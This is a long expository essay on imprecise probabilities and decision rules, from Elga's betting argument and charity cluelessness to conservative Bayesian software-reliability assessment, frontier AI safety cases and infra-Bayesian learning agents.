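|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −10 | +15 | 12.5 | −5 |
| Bet B | +15 | −10 | −7.5 | 10 |
| Both | +5 | +5 | 5 | 5 |

The person knows in advance that both bets are coming, learns nothing about the weather in between, and values money in proportion to its amount. Someone with a single probability $p$ of rain would accept at least one bet, because A is worth $15 - 25p$, which is positive below 60%, and B is worth $25p - 10$, which is positive above 40%. But with the interval, either bet could be good or bad, so maximality permits the person to refuse A and then B, and end up with nothing instead of the guaranteed 5 from accepting both.

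Elga's main premise is that no perfectly rational person would do this. He argues that every account of choice with sets of probabilities either permits it or has some other serious fault, and concludes that perfectly rational people have exact probabilities. (He allows that two such people might have different ones on the same evidence.)

The figures themselves are coherent in Walley's sense, with lower expectations of −5 and −7.5 for the two bets and +5 for the pair. The trouble comes from judging each bet alone, which organisations do too. Suppose the developer, whose release gamble is (10, −990), can also buy an insurance policy that costs 5 units and pays 1,000 if the system fails. Release has a lower expectation of −10 and the policy, (−5, 995), has one of −4. If one committee decides on release and another on insurance, and both use Γ-maximin, they will refuse both, although the two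 together gain 5 units whatever happens. (This assumes that the payout makes good the harm, which is doubtful if the people harmed don't receive it.)

### Thinking ahead

A person who follows Γ-maximin accepts both of Elga's bets if they reason backwards from the second. If they have already accepted A, accepting B guarantees a total gain of 5, while refusing it leaves A alone, with a lower expectation of −5, so they accept B. If they have refused A, accepting B has a lower expectation of −7.5 and refusing it is worth 0, so they refuse B. At the first step, they foresee that accepting A leads to 5 and refusing it leads to 0, so they accept A.

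Elga had overlooked this. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), he concedes that the rule escapes his criticisms and credits Teddy Seidenfeld, Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich with the point. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also argues that Elga had not shown that imprecise models fail his test. The drawback of this reply is that it depends on accepting Γ-maximin, which sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information, as in the coin example of dilation. Mogensen adds that rationality may permit such pessimism but surely doesn't require it.

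Knowing in advance that B will be offered does not by itself answer the objection to maximality. The rule permits either accepting or refusing B whether or not the person has accepted A, so the person can't predict the second choice and has no decisive reason to accept A.

Elga considers three ways of linking the choices. The first lets actions change beliefs. Refusing A would narrow the interval for rain to between 60% and 80%, and the person would then want B. But if somebody's interval permits wearing either a rain poncho or a suede jacket, this proposal implies that putting on the poncho should make them confident of rain, even though what they wear is no evidence about the weather.

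Another proposal is that anyone who refuses A must at the same time plan to accept B, and must then follow the plan. Elga replies with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. In one situation she has refused A and is now considering B. In another, she is considering B but was never offered A. Her beliefs about the rain and the consequences of accepting or refusing B are the same in both situations, so he thinks rationality can't require her to accept B in one and leave it optional in the other. He finds a bare rule against breaking plans about as plausible as a rule against breaking mirrors. Some philosophers defend such a rule, arguing that people who keep to their plans tend to satisfy their desires better.

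The third proposal judges whole sequences of choices, so each refusal is permissible but refusing both bets is not. Its drawback is that Sally can be irrational without making any irrational choice. Elga also thinks it fails for the same reason as the planning proposal, because refusing B would complete a forbidden sequence in one situation but not in the other.

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, maintains that people with indeterminate beliefs can avoid such losses without acting against their preferences. In a separate comment, DiGiovanni explains that a plan need never require an action that is worse, from the person's current perspective, than some alternative. In Elga's case, a person who refuses A and plans to take B can still take B when the time comes, because B is no worse than refusing under at least one distribution. This makes the plan easy to follow,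 but it doesn't answer Elga's objection about whether Sally would be irrational to abandon it.

### Betting at the midpoint, or refusing both

A person could also bet as if the probability were the midpoint of the interval, here 45%, and would then accept both bets. But a ticket that pays $100 if it rains would be worth exactly $45 to that person, and Elga asks why evidence too thin to support an exact probability should support an exact price. A worse problem, which Elga's errata credit to Sarah Moss, is that someone who follows this rule may bet in a way that no rational person with exact probabilities would. In the earlier football match, for example, the midpoints of the three intervals are 5/12 for a win, 3/8 for a draw and 1/6 for a loss, which add up to 23/24. Someone who priced each ticket at its midpoint would sell all three for slightly more than 23/24 in total and then owe exactly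 1.

The remaining reply is that refusing both bets is not irrational. Levi accepted that his theory permits this. He saw no obligation to use the same distribution for two separate choices, and thought that requiring this would make probability judgements too rigid over time. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, they also argue that the same reasoning would show that no two goods are ever incommensurable. A person who can't rank two careers could also make a series of choices that leaves them plainly worse off than another series would have.

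A person who gives this reply forgoes 5 units, and Elga admits that he has no further argument against somebody who accepts that. In practice, the loss is easy to avoid. Anyone who knows that both bets are coming can apply maximality to the four possible plans. Maximality rules out refusing both bets, because accepting both is worth 5 more under every distribution. An organisation can write down the chosen plan and hold its committees to it. Elga's argument has more force against people who face their choices one at a time and can't commit to a plan.

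### Charity and the distant future

Mogensen gives the best-known argument that maximality leaves too much open, although he presents it as a problem for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. He compares the Make-A-Wish Foundation with the Against Malaria Foundation. Make-A-Wish grants wishes to seriously ill children, for about $7,500 each on average. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes bed nets, and the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that it saves a young child's life for about $4,500. Effective altruists usually consider this choice easy.

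However, a donation also has long-term consequences that could matter far more than the child's life. Mogensen cites an estimate by Nick Bostrom that lowering the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. On that scale, raising the risk by one in $10^{16}$ would cancel out one saved life, and nobody can rule out an effect that small. Saving children may increase the population, or reduce it if parents respond by having fewer children, and studies have produced conflicting results. A larger population might damage the environment but also speed up innovation. Mogensen concludes that a reasonable set of distributions will include some under which Make-A-Wish does more good, and maximality then permits either donation.

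Mogensen expects similar results for work aimed directly at the long-term future, including reducing the risk of extinction from AI, because nobody can observe whether such work achieves its ultimate aim. E-admissibility might be stricter. If bed nets do harm by increasing the population, for example, then family planning should do more good than granting wishes. If every such worry has its own remedy, granting wishes is never the best option, but he isn't sure that there are remedies with good enough evidence.

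The argument's weak point is its assumption that a rational person's set of probability distributions must be wide enough to include some that favour Make-A-Wish. Mogensen says he can't prove this and relies largely on intuition. He also doesn't insist on maximality. He is inclined to believe the usual rankings of charities, but he knows of no decision theory that supports them without understating the uncertainty.

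DiGiovanni thinks the problem is the attempt to count all consequences impartially, since maximality gives the usual advice about everyday goals. For example, no plausible distribution makes wandering blindly in the road safer than using the pavement. This also explains why maximality can be useful to the developer, whose payoffs cover only a trial period. If the developer added the release's effects over the next thousand years, the interval might widen so much that no amount of testing could settle the choice.

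### Is a best guess good enough?

DiGiovanni's main example is a campaign to pause AI development. A pause could give safety research and political institutions time to catch up, but it could also come too early to help, or restrain only the careful developers. Someone who has weighed all this may be unable to say whether a pause makes a catastrophe more or less likely, and may still not regard the two as equally likely. Suppose an open letter in favour of a pause then grows from 34,000 signatures to 40,000. If the two possibilities had been exactly balanced, this small piece of evidence would make one more likely than the other, but an indeterminate comparison may well stay indeterminate, even though every distribution in the set shifts slightly. DiGiovanni does not claim that beliefs about a pause must be indeterminate.

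In a simpler case from an online discussion of cluelessness, a woman is considering a job in AI safety but can't tell whether taking it would speed up AI development, which she is confident would be bad. Her probability that it would do so ranges from 40% to 60%. If speeding up is worth −1 and slowing down +1, the expected value of the job's effect on the pace of AI ranges from −0.2 to +0.2. Under maximality, a separate benefit of 0.1 would not settle whether she should take the job, but a benefit of 0.3 would.

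One participant replied that the interval was suspiciously convenient because it is centred on 50%. An interval from 40% to 55% would still include values on both sides of 50%, but its midpoint would favour the job. The participant also argued that replacing exact estimates with ranges throws away information and leads to worse predictions, at least for people with some training in forecasting. On this view, people should use their best guess because it beats chance.

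DiGiovanni accepts that good forecasters of geopolitical events do better than chance with exact numbers. He doubts how far this applies to the distant future, where nobody has a track record and tiny differences in probability can decide the result. Moderate imprecision about separate questions can also compound into substantial imprecision. If an outcome requires five independent steps, each with a probability between 40% and 60%, its probability is between about 1% and 8%. He also replies that the guess someone would give if forced to can count as one more piece of evidence without becoming that person's belief.

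He also doesn't think that people need a best guess in order to act. Where maximality leaves several options, they can choose on other moral grounds, such as a duty to help end a present wrong or a refusal to do certain kinds of harm. This is reasonable for an individual donor. In a safety decision, however, a developer and a regulator may have very different grounds, so the dispute shifts to whose grounds should count, and somebody has to decide that.

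### Trimming the set and grading the options

DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, takes the argument further. Because people can't conceive of many of the futures their actions affect, he concludes that they can't compare strategies by their total impartial value. People have begun using Elga's paper again to argue against this conclusion, as Grilo (2026) does in the July post *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*. In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum held a competition for critiques, which drew 76 essays.

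One entry proposed *trimmed maximality*, which ignores a small margin at each edge of a set of distributions. DiGiovanni admits that these edges are vague, yet under maximality a single distribution at the edge can block a preference that all the others support. Suppose the developer's interval for the probability of failure runs from 0.1% to 1.05%, and release is better than holding whenever that probability is below 1%. Maximality doesn't recommend release, because the interval extends above 1%. Trimming a tenth of the width from each end lowers the upper limit to 0.955%, so trimmed maximality recommends release.

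But trimming is ordinary maximality with a smaller set, and the verdict still changes abruptly when the original upper limit passes 1.1% instead of 1%. The effect of trimming also depends on how one describes the uncertainty. Cutting a tenth from each end of the developer's actual interval, 0.1% to 2%, leaves 0.29% to 1.81%, and the choice stays open. If the same interval is described as one failure in $N$ trials, with $N$ from 50 to 1,000, the same cut leaves $N$ from 145 to 905, or about 0.11% to 0.69%, and release wins outright. In safety work, trimming also removes the worst cases, which an assessor should have a specific reason to drop. According to the entry, trimming is unlikely to resolve deep uncertainty about the far future, where the disagreement runs through the middle of the set.

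Magnus Vinding's *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, which came joint second according to Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, starts from a similar complaint. Imagine an action that might at worst add a nanosecond of torture and might at best prevent a lifetime of it for many victims. Maximality permits doing nothing. Vinding argues that distributions differ gradually in how plausible they are, and that the case for an option should come in degrees too. One simple measure compares an option with doing nothing when its expected value could be positive or negative:

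$$D(f) = \frac{\underline{E}(f) + \overline{E}(f)}{\overline{E}(f) - \underline{E}(f)}.$$

The measure runs from −1 to 1. For the developer's release it is (−10 + 9)/19, or about −0.05, a very slight case for holding. Its sign is the same as under Hurwicz's rule with equal weight on the best and worst cases, and its size indicates how strong the case is.

This measure uses only the two extreme distributions in the set, which are often the least plausible. It doesn't weight the distributions by plausibility, even though plausibility motivates the proposal. If one reviewer raises the developer's upper limit from 2% to 3%, the score falls from −0.05 to −0.38.

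One of the judges pointed out another problem with comparing midpoints. Suppose option A is worth 1, −1, −1 and −1 under four distributions, and option B is worth 0, 0, 0 and −2. The midpoint of A's range is 0 and that of B's is −1, so A ranks higher. Now add the same background prospect to both, worth −1, −1, 1 and 1. The midpoints become −1 for A and 0 for B, and the ranking reverses, although the difference between the options is unchanged under every distribution. Vinding replied that such a reversal might be defensible, and that grading does not depend on midpoints. Another participant questioned the whole approach, arguing that if each distribution is one admissible reading of the evidence, nothing in the set shows which ones deserve more weight.

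The three judges were Mogensen, DiGiovanni and DiGiovanni's collaborator Jesse Clifton. Aldred and Tremlett report that the essays did not significantly change the judges' minds. This is weak evidence about who was right, because two of the three had written the arguments being criticized.

### Do exact probabilities perform better?

Simulations can test, at least in simple settings, whether exact estimates lead to better decisions. In *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance*, Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025) had artificial agents bet on a coin of unknown bias. In each game an agent saw four tosses and then bet on heads, bet on tails or abstained. A bet on heads cost a random price $\delta$ between 0 and 1, a bet on tails cost $1 - \delta$, and a winning bet paid 1. Each test had 1,000 games with the same coin, whose probability of heads was 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. The agents remembered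 all earlier tosses.

| Agent | How it forms beliefs | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Stan | One prior, uniform over all biases | Best overall |
| IB-Optimist | A set of priors, each updated by Bayes' rule | As good as Stan at moderate biases, worse at extreme ones |
| AC-Optimist | The same set, minus priors that made the data less than 75% as probable as the best prior did | Not significantly different from IB-Optimist |
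| MLAC-Optimist | As AC-Optimist, but using only the interval for the more frequent side | Close to Stan at extreme biases, worse at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 |

The three "Optimists" use Hurwicz's rule with a weight of 3/4 on the best case, because that rule did best for imprecise agents in earlier tests. Alpha Cut, the method of dropping priors, should help an agent escape belief inertia, but it can also lead to a sure loss. After eight heads in nine tosses, AC-Optimist puts the probability of heads at no less than 0.74 and that of tails at no less than 0.69. At those buying prices, it would pay 1.43 for a pair of tickets, one on heads and one on tails, that together return exactly 1.

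The same nine tosses show why the imprecise agents lose money. Suppose the price of heads is 0.7. Stan's probability of heads is 9/11, or about 0.82, so Stan bets on heads. IB-Optimist's interval runs from 0.08 to 0.98. The weighted value is 0.06 for a bet on heads and 0.39 for a bet on tails, so IB-Optimist bets on tails. This is a mistake if the coin lands heads nine times in ten.

Peden and colleagues call this problem the "Ambiguity Dilemma": a wider set of priors represents ignorance better but performs worse. Part of the gap, however, comes from their choice of set, which runs from a prior equivalent to 99 heads and 1 tail to one equivalent to 1 head and 99 tails. In the imprecise Dirichlet model this corresponds to $s = 100$, whereas Walley and Bernard favoured 1 or 2, and Stan's prior has $s = 2$. With $s = 2$ and no limit on the expected proportions, the interval starts even wider,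 at 0 to 1, but after the nine tosses it has narrowed to between 8/11 and 10/11. An Optimist with that interval would bet on heads, as Stan does. One game can't show how such an agent would do over a whole test, but it suggests that the width of the first interval matters less than how much data it takes to shift the priors.

Caution also has little chance to help in this task. If the true probability of heads is $\rho$, a bet on heads is worth $\rho - \delta$ and a bet on tails is worth $\delta - \rho$. At least one of these values is always zero or more, so an agent that knew the bias would have no reason to abstain. Losses never exceed 1, the agent gets feedback after every toss, and the coin never changes. Peden and colleagues say that their task does not cover all decision problems. Caution was more useful in the simulated drives by Löhr and colleagues, where it prevented crashes.

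## Worst-case priors in software and AI safety assessment

Software that shuts down a nuclear reactor has to work the first time, so assessors must judge it beforehand from tests and what they know about how its developers built it. They rarely know enough to justify a complete prior. *Conservative Bayesian inference* (CBI) lets them state only the probabilities that their evidence supports. It updates every prior that fits those statements and reports the worst result.

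### The optimisation problem

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, state the problem in a general form. Let $X$ be the unknown probability that the software fails on a demand, which is an occasion when it has to act. The assessor divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals $I_1, \dots, I_n$ and gives each interval a probability $p_i$. The worst case is then

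$$\inf_{P} \frac{E_P[f(X)]}{E_P[g(X)]} \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(X \in I_i) = p_i \;\text{ for } i = 1, \dots, n.$$

Here $g(x)$ is the probability of the test results if the failure probability is $x$, and $f(x)$ is the probability of those results followed by the future event of interest. If the software has handled $k$ demands without a failure and the assessor wants to know whether it will handle $m$ more, then $g(x) = (1-x)^k$ and $f(x) = (1-x)^{k+m}$. Both formulas assume that the demands are independent and equally likely to cause a failure.

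Infinitely many priors fit the assessor's statements, but the search only has to consider one point in each interval. To see why, pick any number $\phi$. A prior gives a ratio below $\phi$ exactly when the expected value of $f(X) - \phi g(X)$ is negative. Each interval contributes $p_i$ times an average of $f - \phi g$ over that interval, and an average is never below the smallest value. So moving all of an interval's probability to the point where $f - \phi g$ is smallest can only bring the total down. (If that point is on an edge that the interval excludes, priors that fit the statements can get as close to the worst case as one likes without reaching it.)

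For failure-free operation,

$$f(x) - \phi g(x) = (1-x)^k\big[(1-x)^m - \phi\big].$$

This is positive for very reliable software, falls below zero as $x$ grows, reaches its lowest value at some point $y_*$, and climbs back to zero at $x = 1$. Intervals below $y_*$ therefore have their probability at the upper end, intervals above it have theirs at the lower end, and the interval that contains $y_*$ has its probability at $y_*$ itself. The worst-case value $\phi^*$ satisfies

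$$\phi^* = \frac{k+m}{k}\,(1-y_*)^m,$$

and it must also equal the ratio calculated from the chosen points. Salako and Muhammad prove that exactly one pair of $y_*$ and $\phi^*$ meets both conditions.

The assessor's beliefs are the stated $p_i$, and the worst prior is the one consistent with those beliefs that gives the most pessimistic conclusion from the evidence. Using it does not require anyone to believe that the failure probability is one of a few exact numbers.

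### A worked case

Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a program's failure probability per demand is at most 1 in 10,000. The program then handles 10,000 demands without a failure. How likely is it to handle another 1,000 without a failure?

The worst prior has 90% of its probability at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 10% at about 2 in 10,000. It might seem worse to put the 10% on software that always fails, but such software would have failed the test, so Bayes' rule would eliminate it. Software that fails twice in 10,000 demands is bad enough to threaten the forecast and still had a 14% chance of passing. The worst-case probability of surviving 1,000 more demands is

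$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.3329 + 0.1 \times 0.1108}{0.9 \times 0.3679 + 0.1 \times 0.1353} \approx 0.901.$$

For 100,000 more demands, $y_*$ changes to about 1.25 in 10,000, and the same calculation gives 0.000042. A Bayesian who starts with a uniform prior over all failure probabilities gets $(k+1)/(k+m+1)$, which is much higher than 0.000042 for this forecast.

| Further demands | Worst case before the test | Worst case after 10,000 clean demands | Highest worst case that clean tests could ever give | Uniform prior after the test |
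|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.814 | 0.901 | 0.905 | 0.909 |
| 100,000 | 0.000041 | 0.000042 | 0.000045 | 0.091 |

Before the test, the uniform prior is the more pessimistic of the two. It gives only a 0.01% chance that the failure probability is 1 in 10,000 or less, and it isn't among the priors that the assessor admits. But it spreads probability all the way down to zero. After the test, the chance that the failure probability is below 1 in 100,000 is almost 10%, and software that reliable has at least a 37% chance of surviving 100,000 more demands. About nine tenths of the 0.091 chance of surviving those demands comes from failure probabilities below 1 in 50,000.

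The assessor did not specify how far below 1 in 10,000 the failure probability might be, so the worst-case prior puts no probability below that value. This makes little difference to the short forecast, because software that fails once in 10,000 demands has a 0.905 probability of completing the next 1,000 without failure, compared with 1 for perfect software. It matters much more over 100,000 demands, where the probabilities are 0.000045 and 1.

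More testing can't close this gap, but evidence from analysing the code can. If a detailed analysis justifies a 10% probability, as part of the original 90%, that the software has no faults at all, the worst case for 100,000 demands rises from 0.000042 to 0.16, which is higher than the uniform prior's figure. The worst case never drops below about 0.11, however many demands lie ahead. The answer then depends heavily on whether that 10% is right. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that claims of extremely high reliability will always depend strongly on such prior judgements.

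### Conservative for which claim?

The worst-case prior for one claim may be too optimistic for another. In the worked case, the worst prior for surviving 1,000 demands gives a posterior probability of 96% that the failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000. If the other 10% of the prior probability sits just above 1 in 10,000 instead of at 2 in 10,000, the clean test barely distinguishes the two possibilities and the confidence stays at 90% after any number of clean demands, so 96% is not a cautious figure. The assessor therefore has to solve a new optimisation problem for every claim.

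CBI also gives only one end of a range. The most favorable prior that fits the assessor's statement puts 90% on a failure probability of zero and 10% on a failure probability of one, which makes survival certain after the test. The probability of surviving 100,000 more demands therefore ranges from 0.000042 to 1, and the low figure mostly reflects how little the assessor has said.

Used as a decision rule, the method is a special case of Γ-maximin with two options. Accepting the software has utility $(1-X)^m$, and rejecting it has a fixed utility equal to the lowest acceptable chance of survival. If a regulator requires a 90% chance of surviving 1,000 more demands, the software in the worked case barely passes.

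### After a failure

If the software fails once during the test, an assessor who has stated only the 90% figure gets a worst case of zero. The harshest prior now puts the 90% on a failure probability of exactly zero, which the failure rules out, and the remaining 10% on a failure probability as close to one as one likes. Software that fails almost every time would almost never handle thousands of demands correctly, but this prior leaves no other explanation for the test results.

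To avoid this, the assessor needs at least three intervals and must give some probability to the software being very reliable but not perfect. To show how much testing the resulting caution requires, Salako and Muhammad take a uniform prior and keep only the probabilities it gives to three ranges, with boundaries at 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000. They then count the demands needed for a 99% chance of handling 46 more.

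| Failures during the test | Demands needed, uniform prior | Demands needed, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 9 | 46,239 | 245,460 |

The worst-case assessor and the Bayesian agree about the three ranges, so the whole difference comes from what the Bayesian assumes within them. The worst-case requirement also depends on the claim being made. Forecasts of 46, 500 and 1,000 demands can be set up so that each requires 4,602 clean demands under the uniform prior, but in the worst case they require 46,861, 49,322 and 51,882. If the upper boundary were above roughly 2 in 10,000 instead of at 1 in 10,000, no number of clean demands after a failure would be enough for any of the three forecasts.

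### Logs that leave out the type of failure

Some systems can fail in more than one way, and their logs may not record which failure occurred. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a monitor in a self-driving car. Each time the driving software proposes a manoeuvre, the monitor either allows it or intervenes. A needless intervention is a false positive, and allowing a dangerous manoeuvre is a false negative. If the monitor makes the car brake and nothing happens, analysts have to reconstruct from recorded data what the car would have done otherwise to tell whether the intervention was needless.

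Let $p$ be the probability of a false positive on one classification and $q$ the probability of a false negative. A detailed log of $n$ classifications, with $k_1$ false positives and $k_2$ false negatives in a known order, has probability

$$p^{k_1} q^{k_2} (1-p-q)^{n-k_1-k_2}.$$

If the log records failures without their types, the formula becomes

$$(p+q)^k (1-p-q)^{n-k}.$$

Suppose the assessor has prior confidence $a$ that the total failure probability $p+q$ meets an engineering target, and wants to know how confident to be, after seeing the log, that it is below some looser bound. With either type of log, the worst-case confidence has the form

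$$\frac{a L_{\text{low}}}{a L_{\text{low}} + (1-a) L_{\text{high}}}.$$

$L_{\text{low}}$ is the smallest probability of the log among monitors that meet the target, and $L_{\text{high}}$ is the largest among monitors that exceed the bound. The harshest prior therefore concentrates on the good monitors least likely to produce the log and the bad monitors most likely to produce it.

An invented example shows how much the missing labels matter. An assessor is 90% confident that the total failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000 and wants to be confident that it is at most 2 in 10,000. The log records one failure in 50,000 classifications.

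| What the log records | What the assessor can rule out beforehand | Worst-case confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A failure of unknown type | A total failure probability below 2 in a million | 99.9% |
| A false positive | A probability below 1 in a million for either type | 87% |
| A false positive | Only a total below 2 in a million | 0 |

In the last row, the assessor's beliefs allow a prior under which good monitors produce false negatives but never false positives. Under that prior, a single false positive shows that the monitor is not good. In the middle row, a good monitor must produce some false positives, but they can be so rare that seeing one is still strong evidence that the monitor is not good. If the assessor had seen no failures, all three rows would show 99.9%.

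Salako and Muhammad get the same pattern with much stricter targets. Their assessor is 90% confident that the failure probability is at most about 1 in 10 billion, and requires 95% confidence in a slightly looser bound. Suppose the monitor fails once after 900 billion clean classifications. If the log doesn't record the type of failure, about 10 billion more clean classifications restore the required confidence. If it does, the monitor needs about 10 trillion, provided the assessor can set a separate lower bound for each type. Without those lower bounds, confidence never recovers. A fleet that makes 100,000 classifications a second would take about a day to make 10 billion and about three years to make 10 trillion.

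### Why caution with a coarse log can mislead

CBI guarantees the worst case only for the data that went into it, so taking the worst prior for the unlabelled log is less careful than it seems. Under any single prior, the confidence with the type unknown is a weighted average of the confidence after a false positive and the confidence after a false negative, so it can't be lower than both. But the worst prior for a false positive is different from the worst prior for a false negative, and an average under one prior can't be at its worst for both. In the example with floors for each type, learning the type lowers the worst-case confidence from 99.9% to 87% whichever type it was, which is the lower half of dilation.

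Salako and Muhammad address this by calculating the worst case for every combination of types that is consistent with the log and reporting the lowest. They note a similar result by P. Popov, who found that treating a self-driving car as a black box with CBI was sometimes less cautious than modelling its separate operating modes.

A developer who decides what to record could make the monitor look safer by keeping a less informative log, so a reviewer has good reason to insist on the lowest figure or on the labels. One could argue that 99.9% is the correct bound for somebody who will never learn the type, but that argument is weak when the developer controls the log.

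### Doubts about independent trials

Driving conditions persist, so the outcome of one classification may help predict the next. Salako and Muhammad therefore also try a model in which the chance of a failure depends on the previous outcome, and the assessor assigns probability $\eta$ to outcomes being independent. The target is a failure probability of at most 1 in 10,000, and the bound is 1 in 100. As failure-free classifications accumulate, worst-case confidence rises steadily if $\eta = 1$, but if $\eta < 1$ it rises at first and then falls towards zero.

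More failure-free testing can reduce confidence in software, as a simplified prior shows. Suppose the prior gives 90% probability to software that fails independently, on average once in 10,000 demands, and 0.1% to software that fails on 2% of demands, all of them in rare, long bad spells. The remaining 9.9% goes to software that fails often and independently, which any long test eliminates. A test of the second kind has a 98% chance of falling entirely within a good spell. After 10,000 demands without a failure, confidence in the first kind is 99.7%. After 100,000 it is 4%, because software that fails once in 10,000 demands would almost never run that long without failing.

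The fall in confidence depends on the good software being no better than its target. If the assessor could justify some probability for much lower failure rates, long clean runs would be less surprising and confidence would take longer to fall. Still, the rare bad spells are a real problem for any test run under similar conditions throughout. Salako and Muhammad find that the two models agree for longer when $\eta$ and the assessor's prior confidence are close to 1.

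### Safety cases for frontier AI

Assessors of AI systems must also judge some claims without a long series of comparable trials, such as whether a company would really shut down a profitable system. A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It can include both these claims and claims that have been tested in many comparable trials. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to assign probabilities to part of a safety case for an advanced AI system that might help people carry out cyberattacks.

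They used Assurance 2.0, a method by Bloomfield and Rushby. It first requires a logically sound argument. Reviewers then look for *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt some part of the argument, and the developer has to answer them or fix the system. Any minor doubts that remain must be explicitly accepted. Probabilities are used only after the argument has been found sound.

The claim in the fragment that Barrett and colleagues examined is that the developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. This depends on detecting the attack within one day, revising the safety case within five, and shutting the system down within one. For illustration, they gave these three claims single-number probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 given the evidence. The argument also relies on four assumptions, for example that a shutdown drill resembles a real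 emergency, and they gave these single-number probabilities of 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8.

Assurance 2.0 offers two ways to combine the probabilities of separate claims. The first multiplies them, which gives 0.17 and assumes independence. The second adds up the doubts, meaning each claim's probability of being false, and subtracts the total from 1. Here the doubts add up to 1.5, so the result is negative and counts as zero. The second method doesn't assume independence, although Barrett and colleagues say it does. The probability that at least one claim is false can never exceed the sum of the doubts, however the claims are related.

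This is the same inequality that gave the lower bound for the two safeguards, and the matching upper bound is the smallest of the seven probabilities. If nobody knows how the claims depend on each other, the probability that all seven hold could be anywhere from 0 to 0.6. The single figure of 0.17 doesn't show that range. Dependence is quite likely here because, as Barrett and colleagues point out, the same budget and staff may support detection, revision and shutdown.

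The range narrows when the doubt about each component is small. To reach 95% confidence in the fragment, each of the seven components needs about 99.3% confidence under either method, which gives bounds of roughly 95% and 99.3%. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such high confidence in claims about future human decisions, and a complete safety case would have many more components.

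Bounds would also change how a reviewer compares defeaters. One defeater is that attackers often go undetected for weeks, and another is that managers might ignore the shutdown procedure. Barrett and colleagues estimate that refuting the first would raise the overall figure from 0.17 to 0.25, and refuting the second would raise it to 0.20. If the dependence is unknown, these figures become ranges of 0 to 0.7 and 0 to 0.6. The first defeater still looks more important, but both lower bounds are 0, so neither refutation would guarantee any confidence in the claim. This fits Bloomfield and Rushby's advice to use the numbers for comparisons and put little weight on their absolute values.

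Barrett and colleagues tested a substitute for a panel of experts as a source of the single numbers. They assigned different professional roles to 50 copies of a language model, GPT-4o-mini, and let them revise their estimates over up to five rounds. On 100 forecasting questions, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of the forecasting site Metaculus. The panel also assessed eight defeaters from the cyberattack case and gave seven of them probabilities of 62% to 73%. Repeated runs differed by only a few percentage points.

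That consistency helps anyone who wants to reproduce the estimate, but it is weak evidence of accuracy. Copies of one model can share the same mistake, so the spread between runs would be a poor basis for an interval. Where a claim rests on repeated trials, such as a series of shutdown drills, CBI could supply a worst-case figure instead. Human practitioners are sceptical as well. In interviews that Barrett and colleagues cite, only one of 19 viewed quantitative confidence methods positively, and 13 viewed them negatively.

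### How developers use safety cases

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new capabilities emerge as models advance. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reported that the company had introduced safety cases and requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

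卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the September guidelines, describes the procedure in more detail. A member of another team looks for flaws in the safety case, independently estimates the risk, and writes a dissenting report. The training team has to reply. Senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the run. If someone later discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security vulnerability, a plan for pausing all affected runs takes effect.

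The dissenting report serves the same purpose as the search for defeaters in Assurance 2.0. The veto works much like Γ-maximin with two options, because training goes ahead only if the most pessimistic reviewer finds it acceptable. The veto also shares Γ-maximin's weakness that a single poorly supported worry can determine the outcome. The written exchange between the dissenter and the training team lets the reviewers check how well supported a worry is before anyone uses a veto.

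## Learning agents that plan for the worst distribution in a set

Conservative Bayesian inference is for an assessor who judges a system from the outside. A learning agent has to act repeatedly, and each result may change what it should do next. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel designed *infra-Bayesianism* for such agents and set out its basic ideas in 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. Each of the agent's hypotheses is a credal set instead of a single distribution, and the agent follows Γ-maximin, choosing the option with the highest lower expectation.

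### When the true environment is missing

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior over hypotheses, each of which gives probabilities for everything the learner might observe. If the prior gives the true hypothesis any positive probability and the learner keeps to the same policy, a theorem by Blackwell and Dubins implies that the learner's predictions will converge to those of the true hypothesis. This guarantee does not hold in general if the prior leaves out the true hypothesis.

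Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, gives a simple example. A learner assumes that a coin has a fixed unknown bias and treats every bias as equally likely, so after $h$ heads in $n$ flips it gives heads a probability of $(h+1)/(n+2)$. The coin actually produces one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. After 63 flips, 42 of them tails, the learner gives tails a probability of 43/65, or about 66%. The next 64 flips are all heads, and the learner needs 21 of them before it considers heads as likely as tails. The same correction takes 43 flips in the following run and longer in each run after that, so more data never fixes the problem.

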